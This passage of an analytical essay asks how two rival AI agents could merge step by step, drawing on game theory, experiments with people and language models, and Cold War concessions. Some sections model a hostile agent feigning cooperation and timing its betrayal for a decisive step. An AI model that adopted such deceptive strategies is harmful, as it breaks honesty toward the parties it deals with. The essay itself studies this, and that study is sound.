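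With these payoffs, the proof guarantees that B will imitate tit-for-tat whenever more than 11/p + 2 steps remain, which is 112 steps if p is 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the merger, so in a merger of 1,000 tiny steps, a hostile B would imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 888.

This result holds in every sequential equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies that are optimal from each point onward, given beliefs that the players update sensibly. It is therefore stronger than the remedies in the previous section, which left mutual defection from the start as another equilibrium. The guarantee is also very conservative. In one of the paper's examples, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, when players actually defect only in the last round.

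### How much trust does a merger need?

The exact numbers are easier to find if the agents take turns. Suppose A goes first at every step and can hand over 10 units, after which B either hands over 10 of its own or keeps them. If A ever refuses, the merger stops. Economists call a single step a trust game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its simplest version is the same game as Hume's two farmers.

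Since A goes first, only B's type matters. A benign B is as good as a reciprocator here, because it always matches units it has seen arrive. So p is A's trust in B.

At the last step, a hostile B keeps its units, so A needs trust of at least 0.6, the same as in a single transfer.

With two steps left, A again needs a 60% chance that B will match. But now a hostile B will sometimes match, because doing so makes A more trusting at the last step. It can't match every time, or A would learn nothing from a match. Suppose A's trust is 0.36, and hostile agents match just often enough to bring the overall chance of a match to 0.6. After a match, A's trust rises to 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, which is just enough for the last step. So A can begin with trust of 0.36. The same argument applies at each earlier step, so each one multiplies the trust A needs by 0.6.

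| Steps left | Trust A needs before it will hand over |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.006 |

If A's trust starts at 10%, a hostile B matches every time for the first five steps. At step six, B keeps its units about a quarter of the time. From step seven on, A's trust is only just high enough for A to continue, and in equilibrium A does so 60% of the time at each step. If A always continued, a hostile B would always match, and A would learn nothing from B's matching.

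A expects to gain about 22 from this and a hostile B expects to gain 30, whereas both would get 0 if the merger unraveled. But the agents complete the merger only about 1.3% of the time. Even when B is benign, A completes it only 13% of the time, because A can't tell a benign B from a hostile one that has behaved just as well.

Smaller steps help a great deal, because a given level of trust makes the same number of final steps risky, whatever their size. With trust of 10%, the last five steps are risky. Those steps contain 50 units of metal in a ten-step merger, but only 5 in a hundred-step merger. In the hundred-step merger, the last ten steps are risky with trust of 1%, and the last 28 with trust of one in a million. Two agents that are almost certainly hostile could therefore still merge most of their metal.

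### Equal, shrinking and growing steps

The sizes of the steps determine how much is at stake once the risky period begins. Three ten-step mergers illustrate this, each with A's trust at 10%. In the first, all the steps are equal. In the second, each step is 30% smaller than the one before. The third has the second merger's steps in reverse order.

| Schedule | First step | Last step | Units in the five risky steps | Chance of completing the merger if B is benign |
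|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 50 | 13% |
| Shrinking | 30.9 | 1.2 | 14 | 54% |
| Growing | 1.2 | 30.9 | 86 | 3% |

Shrinking steps are best here, as they were when the agents had no doubts about each other. A hostile B gains less by waiting when later steps are smaller, so A can continue more often without giving B too much reason to wait. This works only if each step is at least 60% as large as the one before, because otherwise a hostile B would not wait.

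Steps that grow over time have the opposite effect. Starting small protects an agent that knows little about its rival, but it leaves most of the metal for the period when a hostile rival stops pretending.

The same problem arises if the merger has a decisive step, after which one agent could seize everything the other still holds. A hostile agent will plan its betrayal for that step, so the steps remaining should be counted to that point rather than to the final transfer. Suppose each agent still holds 50 units at step six, when it is due to hand over the block that runs its defences. With trust of 10%, only the first step is safe. This is another reason to put a decisive step late.

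### Which kind of doubt?

The 1982 result depends on what A thinks B might be. A reciprocator hands over its last units to any partner that has been honest so far, but when both agents move at the same time, a benign agent does so only if it expects its partner to hand over too. It won't expect this of a partner it knows to be hostile.

Kreps and colleagues also consider this case. If everyone knows that A is hostile, doubt about whether B is benign is not enough. A will defect at the last step, so even a benign B will defect there. A then has no reason to cooperate in the step before, and the whole game unravels. Cooperation can last until the final few rounds only if each agent thinks the other might be benign, and even then it might never start. If the agents take turns and A always goes first, doubt about B alone is enough.

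Other kinds of doubt can produce other outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that models of this type can support equilibria with any level of cooperation. A has reason to be honest if B might be a reciprocator, but if A feared that B might be programmed to reward some other behaviour, A could have reason to adopt that behaviour instead. To predict what two agents will do, one would need to know which unusual types each thinks the other might be.

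Kreps and colleagues also don't explain why A should have any doubt. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* offers an explanation for human societies. In its model, rational players and tit-for-tat players evolve side by side, so a player has good reason to think that a stranger might reciprocate. Two AI agents without such a population would need some other reason, such as evidence about how their developers trained them.

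### Would certainty really stop the merger?

Game theorists disagree about whether perfectly rational players would follow backward induction, even when the players have no doubt about each other's types. Aumann's theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) implies that two agents taking turns would never start to merge if their rationality were common knowledge.

Now suppose that A hands over its first 10 units anyway. B expected A to defect at later steps because A was rational, but a rational A was not supposed to hand over anything, so it is no longer clear what B should expect. If B might match the transfer, A could have had a good reason to go first.

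Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that this question can't be set aside. A rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if it left. If it did leave, the others would be foolish to ignore the evidence that it wasn't behaving as the theory predicts. Binmore's example is a three-move centipede game. The first player stops immediately, but the second would have continued with a probability of one third. At that probability, the first player does equally well by stopping or continuing, so either choice is rational.

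The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny went further and argued that common knowledge of rationality can undermine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains the problem with a game in which A moves first, B second and A third. By the usual reasoning, A stops immediately if B knows that A is rational, and A knows both that B is rational and that B knows A is rational. But if B also knows everything A knows, B can work out that A will stop immediately and that B's turn will never come. If B's turn does come, something B "knew" must have been false. The argument therefore works only if the players know a certain amount about each other, and it breaks down at the second move if they know any more.

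Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, concluded that players cannot keep believing in each other's rationality throughout every possible play of a game. Because that shared belief can lapse, departing from backward induction can be rational even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, called the objection unsound and gave a new proof that avoids it. The proof doesn't depend on how players would behave at moves they never reach. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that each player will choose rationally whenever its turn actually comes. Consider the last turn that the players could reach. The player who moves just before that turn knows that the other player will stop there, and would gain by stopping first. So the players can't reach that turn unless it is the first one, which means that A stops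 immediately.

This seems to settle the matter for centipede games, including a merger in which the agents take turns and stop for good after a betrayal. But Aumann notes that the players must know about each other's rationality with absolute certainty, and that even belief with probability 1 is not enough. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), Binmore later accepted that Aumann's claim can be justified under a suitable meaning of "knowledge".

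Aumann's theorem also doesn't cover what B should do once A has handed over 10 units, because that act shows the theorem's assumptions were false. Some of its defenders reply that B should treat every move as the start of a new game and assume that everyone will be rational from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this reasonable after one surprise but less so when surprises are frequent. Under this rule, B would still have to expect A to defect next time even if A had handed over its units five times in a row.

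So backward induction is correct for two agents that are completely certain of each other at the start, but it works poorly when they are only nearly certain. In a merger of a hundred steps taken in turns, a one-in-a-million chance that B is benign is enough to make the first 72 steps safe.

### When agents can read each other

The philosopher David Gauthier called an agent transparent if others can see its intentions completely. Transparency may not always help rivals that don't trust each other, because it removes the doubt that gives a hostile agent a reason to behave well.

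In the earlier ten-step merger, A goes first and gives B a 10% chance of being benign. If A can read B perfectly, and B knows this, then one time in ten A finds that B is benign and they complete the merger. The other nine times, A finds that B is hostile and they never start. Compared with A being unable to read B at all, this raises the chance of completing the merger from 1.3% to 10% but lowers A's expected gain from about 22 to 4.

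Imperfect reading can do harm too. Suppose both agents see the result of a test that identifies B's type correctly 90% of the time. If the test finds B benign, A's trust rises to 50%, and the first eight steps are safe. If it finds B hostile, A's trust falls to about 1.2%, and only the first step is safe. The second result is much more common, so on average about 2.3 steps are safe, compared with five without the test.

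The damage occurs only if the agents know what each has learned. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the second player knows that the first is not a reciprocator, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first player still acts like a reciprocator in the hope of deceiving the second, and the second pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation. The same happens if both know the truth and both know that they know it, as long as there is doubt at some higher level. An agent that secretly read a hostile rival would therefore not stop the merger at once, but it would be better able to get out in time.

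Transparency is most useful when it reveals a reciprocator. If A goes first and can see that B will match every transfer, including the last, they can complete the merger even if A is hostile, because A never has a chance to exploit B. If they move at the same time, a hostile A that recognises B as a reciprocator will be honest for nine steps and defect on the tenth.

The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a rule called reciprocal cooperation that would protect B from this. An agent that follows it cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in return but would defect if the agent defected. Danielson wrote programs that could read each other and follow an approximate version of the rule. This was difficult because two programs that each wait for the other's decision can loop forever. His program cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defect.

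Even if A could read B's present intentions, A would also need to see that B's rule was fixed, or that B would still want to follow it at the last step. Otherwise, B might sincerely intend to match every transfer and then change its mind at step ten, when it has nothing more to gain from A.

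## What have experiments with people and AI models found?

The theory predicts that benign players can identify each other through a concession of the right size, and that selfish players who know which round is the last will defect from the start. In experiments, people are much less successful at identifying each other this way than the theory predicts, but they cooperate for much longer.

### A test of the reassurance game

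Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They paired players at random and made each one benign or hostile by setting their payoffs. The second round paid the amounts in the earlier table, in dollars. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Between rounds, they could win 50 cents by guessing their partner's type, and they said how sure they were.

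Cooperation followed the pattern Kydd's theory predicts. At the lowest stakes, many hostile players also cooperated in the first round, so benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of them, but few benign players risked cooperating. Two benign players were therefore most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

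Benign pairs still cooperated far less often than the theory predicts. In 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every benign pair should cooperate in the second round. With all trust levels combined, the highest rate was just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. With trust of 2/3, the rate peaked at 54%. With trust of 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes, which counts against Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other however little trust they start with.

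Many players were too cautious. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more, given how people actually played. When trust was 2/3 and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for defecting. The cautious players guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. People did not improve with practice, although each session repeated the game at least 24 times.

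An AI agent that calculated exactly would not make this mistake, but it might have to allow for a partner that does. The players also couldn't talk to each other, whereas two agents planning a merger could. On the other hand, the players had only a few dollars at stake, a betrayed player soon started again with a new partner, and no player could eliminate another. People who are this wary over a dollar might be even warier if a betrayal could eliminate them.

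### When starting small wastes time

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested whether people do better when they can start small. In their experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played as senders and receivers. In each round, the sender decided how much to trust the receiver, who then either returned the trust or defaulted. One group of senders could choose no, low, medium or high trust, while another could choose only no trust or high trust. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so nobody knew when the game would end.

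These were the points in the basic version, with the sender's first:

| Sender's choice | Receiver returns the trust | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24, 15 | 24, 15 |
| Low trust | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium trust | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High trust | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

Senders risked 4 points to gain 8 if they chose low trust, and 24 to gain 32 if they chose high trust. They knew that one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

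Kartal and colleagues scored each pair's joint earnings on a scale where 0 is what the two would earn without any trust and 1 is what they would earn from full cooperation.

| Version of the game | Sender can start small | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Cooperation gains the sender less | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation gains the sender less, and three receivers in eight always default | 0.13 | 0.01 |

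Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the last version, a sender with no middle option gained from trusting only if the chance of meeting a reliable receiver was at least about 33%. Few senders took that risk, so the option of starting small led to some cooperation that would not otherwise have happened. In the basic version, the chance had to be only 16%, and most senders were ready to trust fully. There, the option of starting small mainly led them to delay the large exchanges that earned the most.

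This suggests that merging in small steps is valuable when trust is too low for a single transfer, which in the metal example means below 0.6. Two agents with trust of 0.9 could merge in one transfer. Dividing it up would limit their risk but delay the gains.

The experiment also suggests that small concessions are weak evidence of how a party will respond to larger ones. In the first round of the basic version, 59% of the human receivers returned low trust, but only 24% returned high trust. In theory, a selfish receiver returns low trust to build a reputation and defaults once the sender offers more.

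Kartal and colleagues chose a game without a fixed end because they doubted that trust could build gradually in a game with a fixed end, where the receiver has less to lose by defaulting as the last round approaches. They point to a 2004 experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which employers and workers dealt with each other for a fixed number of periods. The successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than working up to them. A merger also has a fixed amount to hand over, which is another argument for shrinking steps.

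### How quickly does cooperation unravel?

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play centipede games for a growing pile of money. By backward induction, the first player should immediately take the larger share and end the game, but most first players didn't.

The economics teaching site EconPort suggests that selfish players may pass, letting the game continue, because they think others might be altruists, as in the 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues. It also suggests that people may experiment and press the wrong key, much as Rosenthal's players made mistakes. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study with ten rounds of each version of the game and reported somewhat faster unraveling.

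It was long unclear whether people learn to unravel. In some experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, players defected earlier as they gained experience, and in others they defected later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one. They concluded that players learn two things at once, with opposite effects on cooperation.

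Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and defect from then on. This shift raises cooperation in the early rounds. Meanwhile, the chosen round gets earlier, because the best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round seven is to start in round six. In one older experiment with ten-round games, cooperation in the first round rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while cooperation in the tenth round fell from 14% to zero.

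In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. Each player earned 51 points per round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult version.

| Game | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
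|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The "trust needed" is based on a measure that Embrey and colleagues borrowed from research on games with no fixed end. Suppose a partner will either cooperate until betrayed or always defect. The measure is the lowest probability of the first kind at which a player does as well by cooperating until betrayed as by always defecting:

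trust needed = loss from being betrayed once / (gain from full cooperation + loss from being betrayed once − gain from betraying once)

It predicted first-round cooperation well, and it helps explain why people cooperate more in longer games. A longer game seems to help mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating, while a player who stops after a betrayal can still be betrayed only once. Many researchers had assumed instead that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. The difficult eight-round game takes twice as many steps of reasoning as the easy four-round game, but the two require the same trust, and people cooperated at similar rates in the first round of both.

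In the ten-step merger, an agent gains 40 from full cooperation, loses 6 if it is betrayed once, and gains 10 by betraying once. The trust needed is 6/(40 + 6 − 10), or about 17%, slightly less than in the easy eight-round game. It would be 50% with four equal steps and 1.5% with a hundred. If AI agents behaved like these students, small steps would make them much more likely to start, and they would get through most of the merger before one of them defected.

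Cooperation declined slowly with experience in the easy eight-round game. Among pairs that began by cooperating, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each player and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could stay above 80% even after long experience, though it was still falling. In the other three games it soon fell below 10%. The difference was due to the payoffs, not the players. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the easy game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

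Two rivals would merge only once, so they couldn't learn to defect by being betrayed in earlier mergers. But an AI agent might be able to simulate thousands of mergers before the real one. It would then start with more experience than these students gained over many games.

### Four hundred games

The long-run forecast depends on whether everyone eventually learns to defect first. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by bringing the same people back for 20 weekdays in a row. The participants, recruited online, played 20 ten-round games a day with randomly drawn partners, and 94 finished the experiment. In each round, a player earned 5 points if both cooperated, 3 if both defected, 7 for defecting while the partner cooperated, and 1 for cooperating while the partner defected.

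Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, and then the unraveling stopped. From the seventh day on, 58 of the 94 players typically cooperated until about round eight and then defected. The other 36 almost never defected first, even though this cost them money every day from the second day on. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. They are reciprocators, since they would cooperate with an honest partner even in round ten. Overall, players cooperated more than 84% of the time.

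A short experiment would have counted too many reciprocators. Many more people seemed to be cooperating on principle on the first day than later, but some gave up after repeated betrayals. One player reported that at first he or she defected only in round ten, then in round nine, and finally in round eight. Cooperation in the last two rounds also recovered overnight, by about 17 percentage points in round nine and 14 in round ten, but declined again during the day.

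The payoffs show why reciprocators could stop the unraveling. Suppose that all the selfish players have learned to defect from round one. Another player could do the same, or could cooperate until betrayed and defect only in round ten:

| Plan | Points against a reciprocator | Points against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from round one | 34 | 30 |
| Wait until round ten | 52 | 28 |

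In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation collapsed completely when the share of reciprocators was below roughly 10%, and it remained stable for 4,000 games when the share was 40%. In the ten-step merger, waiting until the last step to defect earns 46 against a reciprocator and −6 against an agent that always defects, while defecting immediately earns 10 against a reciprocator and 0 against an agent that always defects. Waiting therefore earns more on average if more than about 14% of partners are reciprocators.

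The experiment doesn't show whether a rival AI agent would be a reciprocator with that probability, because the answer depends on why people refuse to defect first. In a survey afterwards, some mentioned the other player's welfare, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. Some thought cooperation served their own interests in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason beyond having chosen to cooperate. An AI agent might share none of these motives. The resilient cooperators also gave up very little. Players earned about two cents a round, and someone betrayed in one game began the next on equal terms. Continuing to cooperate with a partner who might take everything would require a much stronger commitment.

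### Language models

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models, but the results date quickly, and several of the published studies tested models that are now mainly of historical interest. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. It cooperated more than an agent pursuing its own payoff would, and changing the incentives had little effect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes. Defection was very common when the stakes were tiny. Mistral Large also defected more as the payoffs rose, and some pairs instructed to be cooperative mostly defected when the game was in Vietnamese.

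In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 standard strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat. The models rarely defected first, retaliated when provoked, and forgave quickly. But when the researchers replaced the opponent's strategy partway through a game, the models took 24.5 rounds longer than people to adapt. If a hostile partner stopped pretending to cooperate during a ten-step merger, a model that slow would not notice until long after the merger was over.

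These habits are easy to change. Lu and colleagues used a small set of worked examples to train GPT-4o either to maximise its own payoff or to choose based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The two versions behaved differently in tasks outside the training games, such as setting prices against a competitor. A model's record in such games is therefore weak evidence about what it will do after more training.

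*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest test so far of reciprocal concessions between AI agents, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one game, two agents play firms that each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If each firm makes its best reply to the other, both produce 5 units and earn 25 per round. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28, but each could then earn more by raising its own output. The agents knew the game would last a set number of rounds.

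The two agents began at 5 units each. In round two, the first agent cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised the other's to 30. It then cut further, the second agent followed, and by round five both were producing 3.75. The researchers also tested a betrayal by making the opponent raise its output in round six. The agent retaliated but went back to 3.75 as soon as the opponent made up for the betrayal with a deep cut. This resembles the repair suggested earlier for the merger, where a cheated agent refuses to go on until it receives the missing units.

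Cooperation broke down only in the last two rounds before the announced end. One agent raised its output slightly in round nine, to 4.5, and in the final round it made its exact best reply, ignoring the other agent's profit. The agents reasoned explicitly about how many rounds remained, but they didn't extend this reasoning back to round one.

That is encouraging for a merger in steps, but the conditions favoured cooperation. The instructions for another game in the study told the agents that they could all gain by lowering their bids, and advised them to signal cooperation, match it and punish exploitation. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit made their best replies to each other, which led to the uncooperative outcome. In larger groups, cooperation also failed when agents could see only the total of the others' choices. As in the experiments with people, a betrayed agent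 lost some profit but could still compete, so its rival could not use an early advantage to put it out of business.

Behavior also depends on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several companies and generations in a set of games that includes centipede games of six and ten moves. The models behave alike when a game calls for competition but differ in their cooperation. Two agents from different developers might therefore make quite different predictions about when a partner is likely to defect.

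In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), the researchers read off the probability that a model would pass at each move of a six-move centipede game, instead of watching it play once. The chance of reaching the end is the product of these probabilities, so a possible drawback of small steps is that each one adds another chance to stop. A model that passes 90% of the time at every move gets through all six only 53% of the time.

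The same would be true of a merger. If each step, whatever its size, carried a 1% chance that one of the agents would break off, they would complete a ten-step merger 90% of the time and a hundred-step merger only 37% of the time. Each agent would lose less from a failure in the longer merger, but failure would be much more likely. Smaller steps make completion more likely only if they make each step safer, as they do for agents that weigh what they could gain by defecting. If errors are equally likely at every step, the agents would do better with fewer steps, or with a way to repair a breach and carry on.

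## How far have rival states got with step-by-step concessions?

Rival states have also tried small concessions, with far more at stake than the players in these experiments had. The best-known attempts come from the Cold War.

### Osgood's plan

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed running the arms race in reverse. In an arms race, each side answers the other's threats with threats of its own. Osgood thought that one side could start a chain of conciliatory steps in the same way, without waiting for a treaty. He called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of his rules for the steps:

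1. Their risk should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated.
2. They should vary in kind and in place, and can be cultural, scientific or economic as well as military.
3. The opponent should not be able to predict them before the announcement.
4. They must reflect a sincere wish to reduce tension, since allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence.
5. The state should announce them publicly beforehand as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form.
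6. The state should keep taking them for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

The last rule allows more patience than the ten-step merger, in which a betrayed agent stops for good. Osgood could be patient because his steps were reversible. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step had to be small enough not to endanger American security but large enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. If Moscow didn't respond, Washington could undo the steps without major losses. Osgood also meant the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. Agents that merge can't undo their steps or keep a deterrent throughout.

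The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, objected that such plans took for granted that the Soviets would be willing to follow. They also overlooked people at home who benefited from the arms race, such as workers in weapons factories. The arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's further objection that nothing in the plan ensures that a party that has been honest so far will stay honest as the stakes rise. A merger in growing steps has the same weakness. In a 1980 article, Osgood put more emphasis on protecting the initiator against defection.

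### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test in the atmosphere while the two sides negotiated a treaty. Within ten days of Kennedy's speech, they had agreed to set up a hotline between their governments, and they signed the test ban in August. Bunn adds that each side reciprocated the other's cuts in defence budgets, in troops at the front in Central Europe, and in the production of fissile material for weapons.

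*The Kennedy Experiment*, by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, gives three reasons why this exchange had begun to stall by the autumn, none of them cheating. Hopes for further agreements had risen higher than the administration wanted, American allies (especially West Germany) objected, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to propose steps of its own, so Washington had to either reciprocate or spoil the new mood. Bunn thinks Etzioni's account ends too early, because it leaves out further initiatives under President Johnson.

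It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent from Ann Arbor. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until much later, and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

The exchange also shows little about how rivals behave when a concession is dangerous, because neither side gave up anything that would limit its later options, and the treaty let both keep testing underground. A hostile state could have taken most of the same steps, so they were weak evidence of good intentions. But the steps did show that two deeply suspicious governments could respond to each other quickly without a formal bargain.

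### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev went much further. When he took power in 1985, relations were again very poor. President Reagan had said in 1981 that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat, and had later called their country an "evil empire". Gorbachev made four main concessions abroad:

| Concession | What the Soviet Union gave up | Could it take this back? |
|---|---|---|
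| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987 | 1,846 missiles, compared with 846 American ones | Yes, by building new missiles |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, 1988–89 | A military presence of about 100,000 troops | Only by invading again |
| Troop cuts, announced at the UN in December 1988 | 500,000 troops, and 10,000 tanks in Europe | Yes, but slowly and visibly |
| No intervention in Eastern Europe, 1989 | Control over its allies | Hardly, without a major war |

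The missile treaty itself took several concessions. Gorbachev at first refused to make a deal on intermediate-range missiles without one on long-range weapons and missile defence. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that he dropped this condition in February 1987 and then agreed to scrap the newly deployed SS-23 missile as well. The treaty also allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* that Gorbachev accepted these inspections because he had already come to see Reagan as trustworthy.

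Kydd counts all four concessions as costly signals and the missile treaty as the first important one. The order fits his theory. The treaty covered only a small share of the two nuclear arsenals, so neither side risked much by signing it. The later concessions would have been much harder for a state that still hoped to dominate Europe, since they gave up tanks and territory it would have needed.

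Western leaders changed their minds gradually. In Red Square in May 1988, Reagan said that the "evil empire" belonged to another era. A senior CIA analyst of the Soviet Union later recalled that for much of that year sceptics could still argue that the country would return to its old ways, but that by the end of it they could no longer dismiss the changes as rhetoric. Even so, Collins (1999) notes in *Reply* that in early 1989 the new Bush administration was offering Gorbachev only "status quo plus". By that autumn, Bush openly hoped that the Soviet reforms would succeed and had made more than a dozen proposals for cooperation.

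But Kydd's account probably starts too late. Trust had begun to grow before the missile treaty because of changes inside the Soviet Union. In 1986, Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Between 1986 and 1988, exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000 a year. Secretary of State George Shultz and other American officials took such reforms as evidence that Soviet aims abroad were changing too.

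Domestic reforms avoid the main difficulty in Kydd's game, where a concession large enough to be convincing may be too dangerous to make. Freeing Sakharov gave the United States no military advantage, so Gorbachev could do it without first deciding whether he trusted Reagan. Such reforms are limited mainly by how much the government is willing to change at home. But a reform is evidence of peaceful intentions only if governments that make it are also less likely to be aggressive abroad, and this link is weaker than the one between tanks and aggression.

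A state may make sacrifices to reassure a rival and still not be believed. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and found that American policymakers misjudged a troop reduction in 1956 but correctly judged the one in 1988. Bowen argues that policymakers believe a signal when the leader who sends it takes a personal political risk, for example by going against the military. They tend not to believe it when the whole country bears the burden and the leader risks nothing.

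### Did economic decline force Gorbachev's hand?

Another explanation is that Gorbachev had little choice. On this view, the Soviet economy was too weak for a new arms race, so Moscow needed better relations with the West and had to accept Western terms. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes this explanation but argues for a different one. Many Americans credited Reagan's military build-up, and Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. But Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their denial doesn't settle the matter, because leaders seldom admit that they gave in.

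If Soviet decline forced the concessions, they were poor evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government in the same position would have made them too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the Soviet Union is benign, and is sure that a benign government would make a particular concession. If a hostile government would make it only 10% of the time, seeing the concession raises the observer's estimate that the Soviet Union is benign to 71%. If a hostile government that was short of money would make it 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 24%.

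Soviet decline works best as an explanation for the concessions that saved money, such as leaving Afghanistan and cutting the army. It explains less well why Gorbachev gave up the use of force in Eastern Europe. Moscow's allies there were a burden, but he still had an army in the region and could have used it, as earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

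Forsberg compares Gorbachev's decision to let Germany reunite and stay in NATO with his refusal, in the same period, to return the Kurile Islands to Japan. Forsberg attributes the difference to trust, which had grown between Soviet and German leaders but not between Soviet and Japanese ones. Soviet weakness alone should have made the islands easier to give up, since Japan was about as powerful as Germany, the islands mattered less to Moscow than East Germany did, and a deal with Japan promised large rewards. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because East Germany was collapsing whatever Gorbachev did, while he could keep the islands by doing nothing.

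According to Collins, the Reagan administration believed that its tough stance had produced the Soviet concessions, so it meant to accept them without making any in return. A party that thinks its rival is conceding out of weakness has reason to keep up the pressure instead of reciprocating. Collins links this attitude to the later Russian sense of betrayal, which helped to delay ratification of the START II arms treaty. He thinks Gorbachev used something like Osgood's strategy, perhaps without knowing it, but the exchange was less reciprocal than Osgood had intended.

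### When both sides must disarm

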